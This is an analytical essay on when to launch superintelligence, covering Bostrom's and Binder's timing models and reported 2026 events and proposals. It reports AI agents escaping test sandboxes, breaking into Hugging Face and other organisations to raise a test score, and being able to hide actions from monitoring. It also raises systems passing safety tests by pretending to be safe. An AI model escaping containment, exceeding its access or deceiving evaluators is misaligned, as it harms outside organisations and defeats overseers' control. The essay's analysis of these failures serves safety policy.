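In the model described so far, safety improves at a steady rate and people can launch whenever they like. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories. Once they have the finished system, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use it to help with their research. He expects safety to improve quickly at first, then more slowly as they run out of easier problems.

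In Bostrom's example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, and then by 25% over the next year. It falls by 5% or 10% a year for the following five years and by 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

These are some of the optimal pause lengths from the paper, counted from the arrival of AGI. They account for discounting, better lives after the launch and risk aversion. The starting risk is the risk of a launch today.

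| Time until AGI, and progress until then | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, risk falls 5% a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years, risk falls 5% a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, risk falls 10% a year | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

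The same few launch times recur in the table because progress in the model slows abruptly after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the best time to launch is usually when a period of rapid progress ends. The table therefore supports a pause of months or a few years only if those periods really are that short.

Bostrom next considers a version of the model in which people can speed up the arrival of AGI as well as pause after building it. If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Even with a starting risk of 80%, the best launch date is 2.8 years before AGI's default arrival. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI becomes possible.

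If AGI arrives after ten years in this case, and people pause for the same 1.3 years, the risk at launch is about 16%, compared with 26% if they build it at once. Building it at once therefore adds about ten percentage points to the chance of extinction, in exchange for saving people who would have died during those ten years.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the death rate. At 2.5% a year, the average person now alive has a 72% chance of living through a successful launch if people hurry, and 64% if they don't. At 0.76% a year, the chances are 73% and 77%, so not hurrying is better. Discounting and better lives after the launch still favour speed, but the case for speed is much weaker at a realistic death rate.

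The best pause also depends on changes in the death rate just before the launch. If medicine had already brought the rate down to 1 in 1,400 when AGI arrived, the best pause in the five-year case would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50%. If the death rate had doubled, perhaps because weaker AI had spread biological weapons, the pause would shorten from 2.2 years to 1.3 for a starting risk of 80%. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need years of trials before they reach most people.

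### A policy instead of a date

In practice, nobody will know the risk exactly. The version of the model with safety tests begins when AGI exists, with the risk equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Whenever research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test. A system with risk r fails with probability r, and the developers revise their estimate of the risk after each result.

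A few tests can usually distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with an 80% risk, because the safer system is 4.5 times as likely to pass each test. They are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because the safer system is then only 1.125 times as likely to pass.

The best plan is now a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep testing after each possible series of results. Developers who follow it launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following average waits, assuming that AGI exists now and that progress slows to 5% a year after the burst.

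| True risk at the start | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.9 years |

The developers have to wait more than a year to launch even a system with a 1% risk, because they don't know how safe it is. Without tests, their best choice would be to pause for 3.9 years with any system. Testing lengthens the average pause to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress after the burst is 10% a year, testing instead shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People still benefit overall, because they don't wait as long for systems that are probably safe.

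Waiting therefore has option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Bostrom stresses that tests are worthless if decision-makers won't act on the results. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system cannot pass by pretending to be safe. AI systems can often detect when people are testing them, so passing a real test would be weaker evidence of safety than passing one in Bostrom's model.

### Whose lives count

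The best time to launch differs even among people now alive. When safety improves by 10% a year, the basic formula gives a launch risk of 48% for someone who can expect to live ten more years and 13% for someone with sixty years left. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers and economists recommend, the best date for everyone together also moves earlier.

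An exception is the view that a life is essentially complete at about seventy and that later years add little. On that view, people should wait much longer to launch, because the old have little to gain and the young could lose decades of life. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue old age only when it brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

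The disagreement is much larger if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered all the people who might eventually live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. Delay would lose some of these lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

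Few people would propose waiting that long, because civilisation might destroy itself in some other way first. In 2021 Binder, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, published a simple model that includes this danger. Humanity has a yearly chance λ of going extinct before superintelligence arrives, and a safe superintelligence would protect it from then on. Waiting a year loses λ(1 − p) of the chance of success and gains kp, so people should launch when

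p = λ / (k + λ).

This is almost the same as the 2026 formula, except that the yearly danger is the death of humanity instead of an individual. In the impersonal view, a person's death during the wait is a loss, but others will live on and eventually benefit from superintelligence. In the person-affecting view, those others count only if they are already alive.

Binder's illustration uses an extinction rate of 0.1% a year and a risk from AI that falls by 10% a year. The table compares this illustration with the basic person-affecting model.

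| Who counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

All three rows use the same rate of safety progress, so the difference between them comes entirely from the danger of waiting, which depends mainly on whose death counts as a loss. Even in Binder's model, people should launch eventually, because humanity would otherwise die out sooner or later under a constant risk of extinction. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few per cent could so easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

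Binder's model also shows how safety research might do harm. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept a risk of about 9% when launching, well above the level that is best for humanity. If researchers publish a method that lowers the risk from 15% to 8%, that government may launch when it would otherwise have waited.

Even a small concern for future people changes the 2026 results. The reader who found the misprint assumed that people would give up 10% of their own expected years for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait 11 years instead of 8 months and still expect 1,008 years of life. The longer wait lowers the risk of extinction from 18.6% to about 6%. The same assumption delays the launch by at least four years in every case in the paper's first table of waiting times. The reader's method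 gives only the longest wait such people would accept, but it makes the person-affecting case for hurrying look fragile.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about what most people care about. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Another replied that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over decades or centuries. Both could be right, since people can care much less about the future than about their families and still be willing to give up a tenth of a very long life for the future's sake.

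### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom does not conclude that governments should adopt his best waiting times. No one has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to delay it may have effects that the equations leave out. He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- It comes too early, seems pointless and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
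- Campaigners lose credibility because nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the danger.
- Development continues in secret, or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security moves AI into military hands, with less public oversight.
- The campaign convinces governments that AI is strategically vital, so they compete harder.
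- Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict because they accuse one another of cheating.
- The economy shrinks, and people start to see life as a struggle over limited resources.
- Existing AI and other threats remain dangerous for longer, without better AI to help.
- The system that enforces the pause makes society more authoritarian.
- An overhang builds up during the pause.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, or the debate becomes too polarised for careful policy.
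- AI companies and officials unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and people never receive the benefits.

The list is useful for designing a pause, but it gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that pauses are harmful on average. Several of the dangers also require opposite conditions, since a pause will drive research abroad only if some people don't obey it, but will not become a permanent worldwide ban if it is easy to evade. Bostrom acknowledges that even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research or make governments prepare more seriously.

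A pause might become permanent even if nobody intends it. The people in charge of a launch might keep putting it off, as swimmers often do at the edge of cold water. Whoever is in charge may also always be healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades, because by the time those decades have passed, a younger group with the same reason to wait will have taken over.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its own lead to pause. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the present lead is only a few months, while many of the best pauses in his tables last 1.3 years or more. A longer pause would need the leading companies, and probably the United States and China, to stop together. He suggests that the two countries could temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors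 check that their biggest data centres are idle.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more of the listed dangers. A worldwide prohibition with proper inspections would prevent countries from moving the work into secret military projects. But it would be the hardest to end, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

### Objections and replies

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison with surgery. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but in the paper somebody else works out the best time to operate on everyone. Bostrom replied that his analysis can inform the decision whoever makes it, and that the real decision-making process will probably be far from ideal. This defends the calculation but not the comparison, because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas a person who refuses a launch still faces the risk. Since a young person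 might reasonably accept a 13% risk and an old person 48%, any launch date would expose many people to a risk they don't want.

Kulveit added that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, or their society to be one they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better. He left the survival of humanity to the impersonal analysis he had postponed, although people now alive also want humanity to continue. Including that wish would lengthen the best wait, judging by the reader's calculation with a 10% sacrifice.

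Another critic objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have gambled the whole future on any small chance of living much longer, and humanity might not have survived. Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more plausible moral view, and that he thinks it worthwhile to find out what each part implies. That is a fair reason to write the paper. But some of its conclusions, including the claim that surgery is the appropriate comparison, do not repeat this qualification, and readers could easily take them as advice.

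According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also mean the expected fraction of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. The danger to each person now alive is the same in both cases. But a launch at 18.6% could then mean the certain death of about 1.5 billion people, which few would call acceptable. Anyone who cares about future generations would instead consider the extinction risk worse, because humanity could recover from losing a fifth of its members. The calculation treats these outcomes as equal because it only adds up the years of life of people now alive.

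Bostrom also observes that a superintelligence with bad aims might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher chance of bad aims than of extinction. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion, because survivors might live in permanent servitude, perhaps under a few powerful people whom the AI obeyed. The model counts every failure as death and nothing worse. If half of all failures instead gave people lives as long as those they would have after a success, and as bad as those lives would be good, the launch risk in the basic case would fall from 18.6% to 12.4%. This change is significant, but smaller than the effect of counting future generations.

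Other readers asked why the main analysis leaves out alternative ways to extend life. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, or if cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) worked, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting. Bostrom agreed that either would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but very few people use them, and research on ageing has been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he saw as another reason to pause as late as possible.

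The advice to build AGI quickly depends most on the assumed size of the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Hanson and Belrose both gave good reason to expect some burst, arguing that researchers learn most from real systems. But if AI improves gradually, researchers learn something about each new model from the one before, and much of the progress comes before anyone has a finished AGI. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a steady 5% a year. Under the same assumptions about discounting and better lives, people should then launch after nearly six years, or after about nine if they are risk-averse, instead of after 1.3 years.

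Bostrom accepts that there may be no single launch, and expects his reasoning to carry over to a gradual one. His reasoning about the harm done by waiting probably does, but it is less clear that people could still use a burst, because they would have to recognise the right moment to pause while companies were already selling slightly weaker systems.

The model also assumes that an AGI cannot cause a catastrophe until people launch it. But researchers would spend the pause testing a system that might be trying to escape, or that might sabotage their safety work as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so an AI can do harm before a company releases it. If an AGI is dangerous before launch, researchers would need secure computers and reliable monitoring from the first day of the pause, and building AGI sooner leaves less time to prepare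 them.

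## The 2026 pauses and the call to pace the frontier

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 where AI systems that companies were still testing or training got into other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in response, and by September the heads of both companies were saying that the industry needed to slow down.

### AI agents that left their tests

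On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. By August, the list of targets had grown to Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although the test was supposed to keep them apart.

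Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had begun a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

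Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. The incidents are still good evidence that current methods of control are unreliable, because nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets.

### What stopped and what restarted

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code. It then paused training, mostly reinforcement learning, three times.

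| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What it wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger research environments that had withstood deliberate attacks, and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs showing how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether the models' aims were sound |
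| Training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Confidence that it had additional safeguards |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that OpenAI continued smaller training runs because it needed evidence from them to restart the largest one. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have needed a similar exception.

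The September pause was broader. To check its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these weaknesses let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, though it did not announce this until 23 October.

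This work was useful and had a clear purpose, which the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter lacked. The pauses were very short. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 6% in 11 days. The pauses gave OpenAI time to make repairs but hardly slowed AI progress.

OpenAI also decided for itself when each condition had been met, and its judgement in August looks poor in hindsight. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after weeks of strengthening its research environments, and the next escape came just over three weeks later. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several further weaknesses found in a trial review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired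 every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually used, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the full, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptable already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard aspirational, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A published safety case would at least let outsiders see why a company thought it could resume training.

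On the same day, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up revenue, so this decision is better evidence of caution than an 11-day pause. But shelving a model prevents only the harm that would follow its release, and OpenAI's agents had done their damage during testing.

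Anthropic's summer pause, announced on 31 August, was narrower. The company stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Its larger delay, to the training of its next model, came later in the year.

### The employees ask for brakes

One week after OpenAI revealed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". "The frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable models at any time. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. According to Fortune, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety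 at Google DeepMind.

They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI agreed that the world might need to slow AI progress at some point, and said it hoped to help develop the tools.

The earlier calculation of option value favours preparations that take few resources, such as building the means to slow AI development without yet using them. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument in support of the letter. He expected that without groundwork, people would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

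The request was also easy to sign because it committed no company to anything. A chief executive who signs it can continue at full speed until the tools exist, and has little reason to speed up their development. Altman went slightly further at the time, saying on a podcast that the industry might have to slow AI development so that society had time to "harden around" new abilities.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

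On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is how an intelligence explosion would start. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

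Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

| Step | Who must act | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Outside experts work inside the company with access like an employee's, check that it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may progress unchecked |
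| Global coordination | The United States, its allies and authoritarian governments | Agreements that each side can verify, as far as this is possible |

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because a company will accept a speed limit more readily if someone can check that its rivals are obeying it. The 2023 letter asked for this verification, but nobody could supply it at the time.

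He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on giving models good aims, study what happens inside them, and test them for longer.

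Amodei gave no figures for how much safer AI would become, but "greatly reduce" is accurate only if safety research is going very well. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, two extra years bring it down only modestly, to 16.2%. If research lowers it by 50% a year, the same two years bring it down to 5%. Amodei has some reason to expect research to go that well, because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

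Amodei used the same reasoning to reject the 2023 pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their aims would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is close to Hanson's and Belrose's view that people learn about safety from real systems. By itself, the argument would justify waiting for ever, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem only because he thinks dangerous models are months away.

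His argument also applies only to research on the models. Companies and governments did not need a model that could deceive people to begin work on evaluators, safety standards and methods of verifying an agreement with China. They could have begun this work in 2023, which would have made Amodei's later steps easier.

### Support, refusal and doubts

Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the proposal too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then doubted research itself would slow and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. This would give society more time to prepare for misuse, but it would not address either of Amodei's reasons. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and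 unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

President Trump refused. His answer, as quoted by Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". Two months later, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted him as calling the technology "almost completely good" and opposing any global regulation that would stifle it, though he also said that people had to watch it and be careful. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

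Trump's objection is strong if a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Alberto thought China was too far behind for an American slowdown to matter. Amodei shares Trump's fear, and he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent the theft of American models. But these restrictions make his third step harder. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A longer American lead makes it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but gives China less reason to join them.

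Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can act alone when it finds a specific fault. Acting alone helps less if the danger comes from the speed of the whole industry, because a company that slows down for that reason falls behind the others and barely reduces the danger. Some of his senior staff seemed more worried than he was. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, and in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

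Other critics wanted much more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted legislators to pause advanced AI development and said this could not wait until 2027.

Amodei's own dates suggest that his call may have come too late. If a dangerous group of agents could exist within 6 to 12 months, it could arrive between March and September 2027. California took a year to replace a vetoed AI bill with a milder one, and Europe took much longer to legislate. Amodei conceded that passing laws can take time, so he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. But he also wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so voluntary standards also depend partly on government action. An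 agreement with China would probably take longer still. Embedded evaluators were the only part of his plan that companies could clearly put in place within his deadline.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster is harder to check than his account of the attack. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were on average shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because engineers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results.

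In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so they are not independent. Despite the increase, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These findings are compatible, because the work that people still lead limits the gain. If AI leads a share a of the work and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of

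1 / (1 − a).

With a = 0.26, the factor is 1.35, and AI would have to lead half the work before the pace doubled. The formula is too simple, because AI also helps with work that people lead, but it shows how AI can rapidly take over work while speeding up progress much less. By November the evidence for acceleration was stronger. The METR estimate that Lifland and colleagues used implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times, though with wide uncertainty. By the same formula, which counts only the work AI leads, AI would have to lead 41% of the work to produce that speedup.

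For an intelligence explosion, rather than a single speedup, each improvement in AI must improve research enough to produce another gain at least as large. Suppose one extra unit of progress leads to f extra units in the next round, f² in the round after that, and so on. The table shows the total from the original unit.

| Gain passed on to the next round (f) | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
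|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 16 | 164 |

When f is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the extra gains shrink and eventually stop, whereas above 1 they grow until something else limits them, such as a shortage of chips. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, which corresponds to f below 1. If they are right, the speedup Amodei described was real but would level off unless the loops strengthened.

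The table also shows why this finding is only partly reassuring. After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are 2.7 and 3.3, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. By the time the difference is obvious, AI may be far more capable. f can also rise as AI takes over more of the work.

Ord argued in 2026 that uncertainty about recursive self-improvement is a reason to prepare now, and the measures he had in mind include a moratorium on superintelligence. This is consistent with his advice on timelines. His 2014 essay favoured leaving most specific work until later, but by 2026 the danger might be near, and there was less time left to wait.

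The argument is strongest for preparations that are useful however the evidence turns out, such as ways to measure AI's contribution to research and to verify that a training run has stopped. An immediate moratorium needs stronger justification because it would delay medical benefits and might create an overhang. Someone who thinks f is below 1 could reasonably support building the means to stop but oppose using them.

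### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
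- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
- They would have to meet set safety standards before making their models more capable.

The waiting period targets the feedback loop by giving people time to examine each model before it helps design its successor. Anthropic adopted a shorter version. When a model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. If a company completes such a model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of this research 8% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days keeps it out 33% to 49% of the time. Progress would slow by less than these percentages because researchers could still use the previous model. The main benefit of a 14-day wait is probably the chance to discover a serious fault.

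Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. It also objected that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. Amodei published the essay 11 days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and some people suspected it was marketing.

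Tech Trenches also gave a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had mentioned it in October in its share-sale documents, where a false statement can have legal consequences. The documents warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's gains relative to its competitors. Amodei had also written in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. A leading company can therefore use its lead to pause, as Bostrom suggests, but it may have little left for the next pause.

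Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts if the companies let them see enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI but found that neither company was giving evaluators full employee access. He thought this was partly to protect trade secrets. He also feared that a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks by writing a document for that purpose, while making its real decisions by different rules. This is a serious weakness because the plan's later steps all depend on verification.

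Amodei still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed that people could build it safely. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would matter because only the first of Amodei's reasons disappears if China stops too.

### Agreements between governments

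On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei wrote that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord could therefore spread his first step to companies that had not promised it, including xAI and Meta. But it is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on speed.

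Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to begin regular talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

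Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. It is unclear whether officials held a formal session by the deadline.

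Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government included this in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported such limits because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and he wanted them to develop these scenarios before a catastrophe forced them to.

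The incident channel is a modest example of such early work. If an escaped AI attacked Chinese computers from an American laboratory, a prompt warning through the channel might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. Officials who use the channel could also gain experience that would help them negotiate a slowdown. But so far, neither the channel nor the spoken promise about military decisions restricts how fast either country may train more capable AI.
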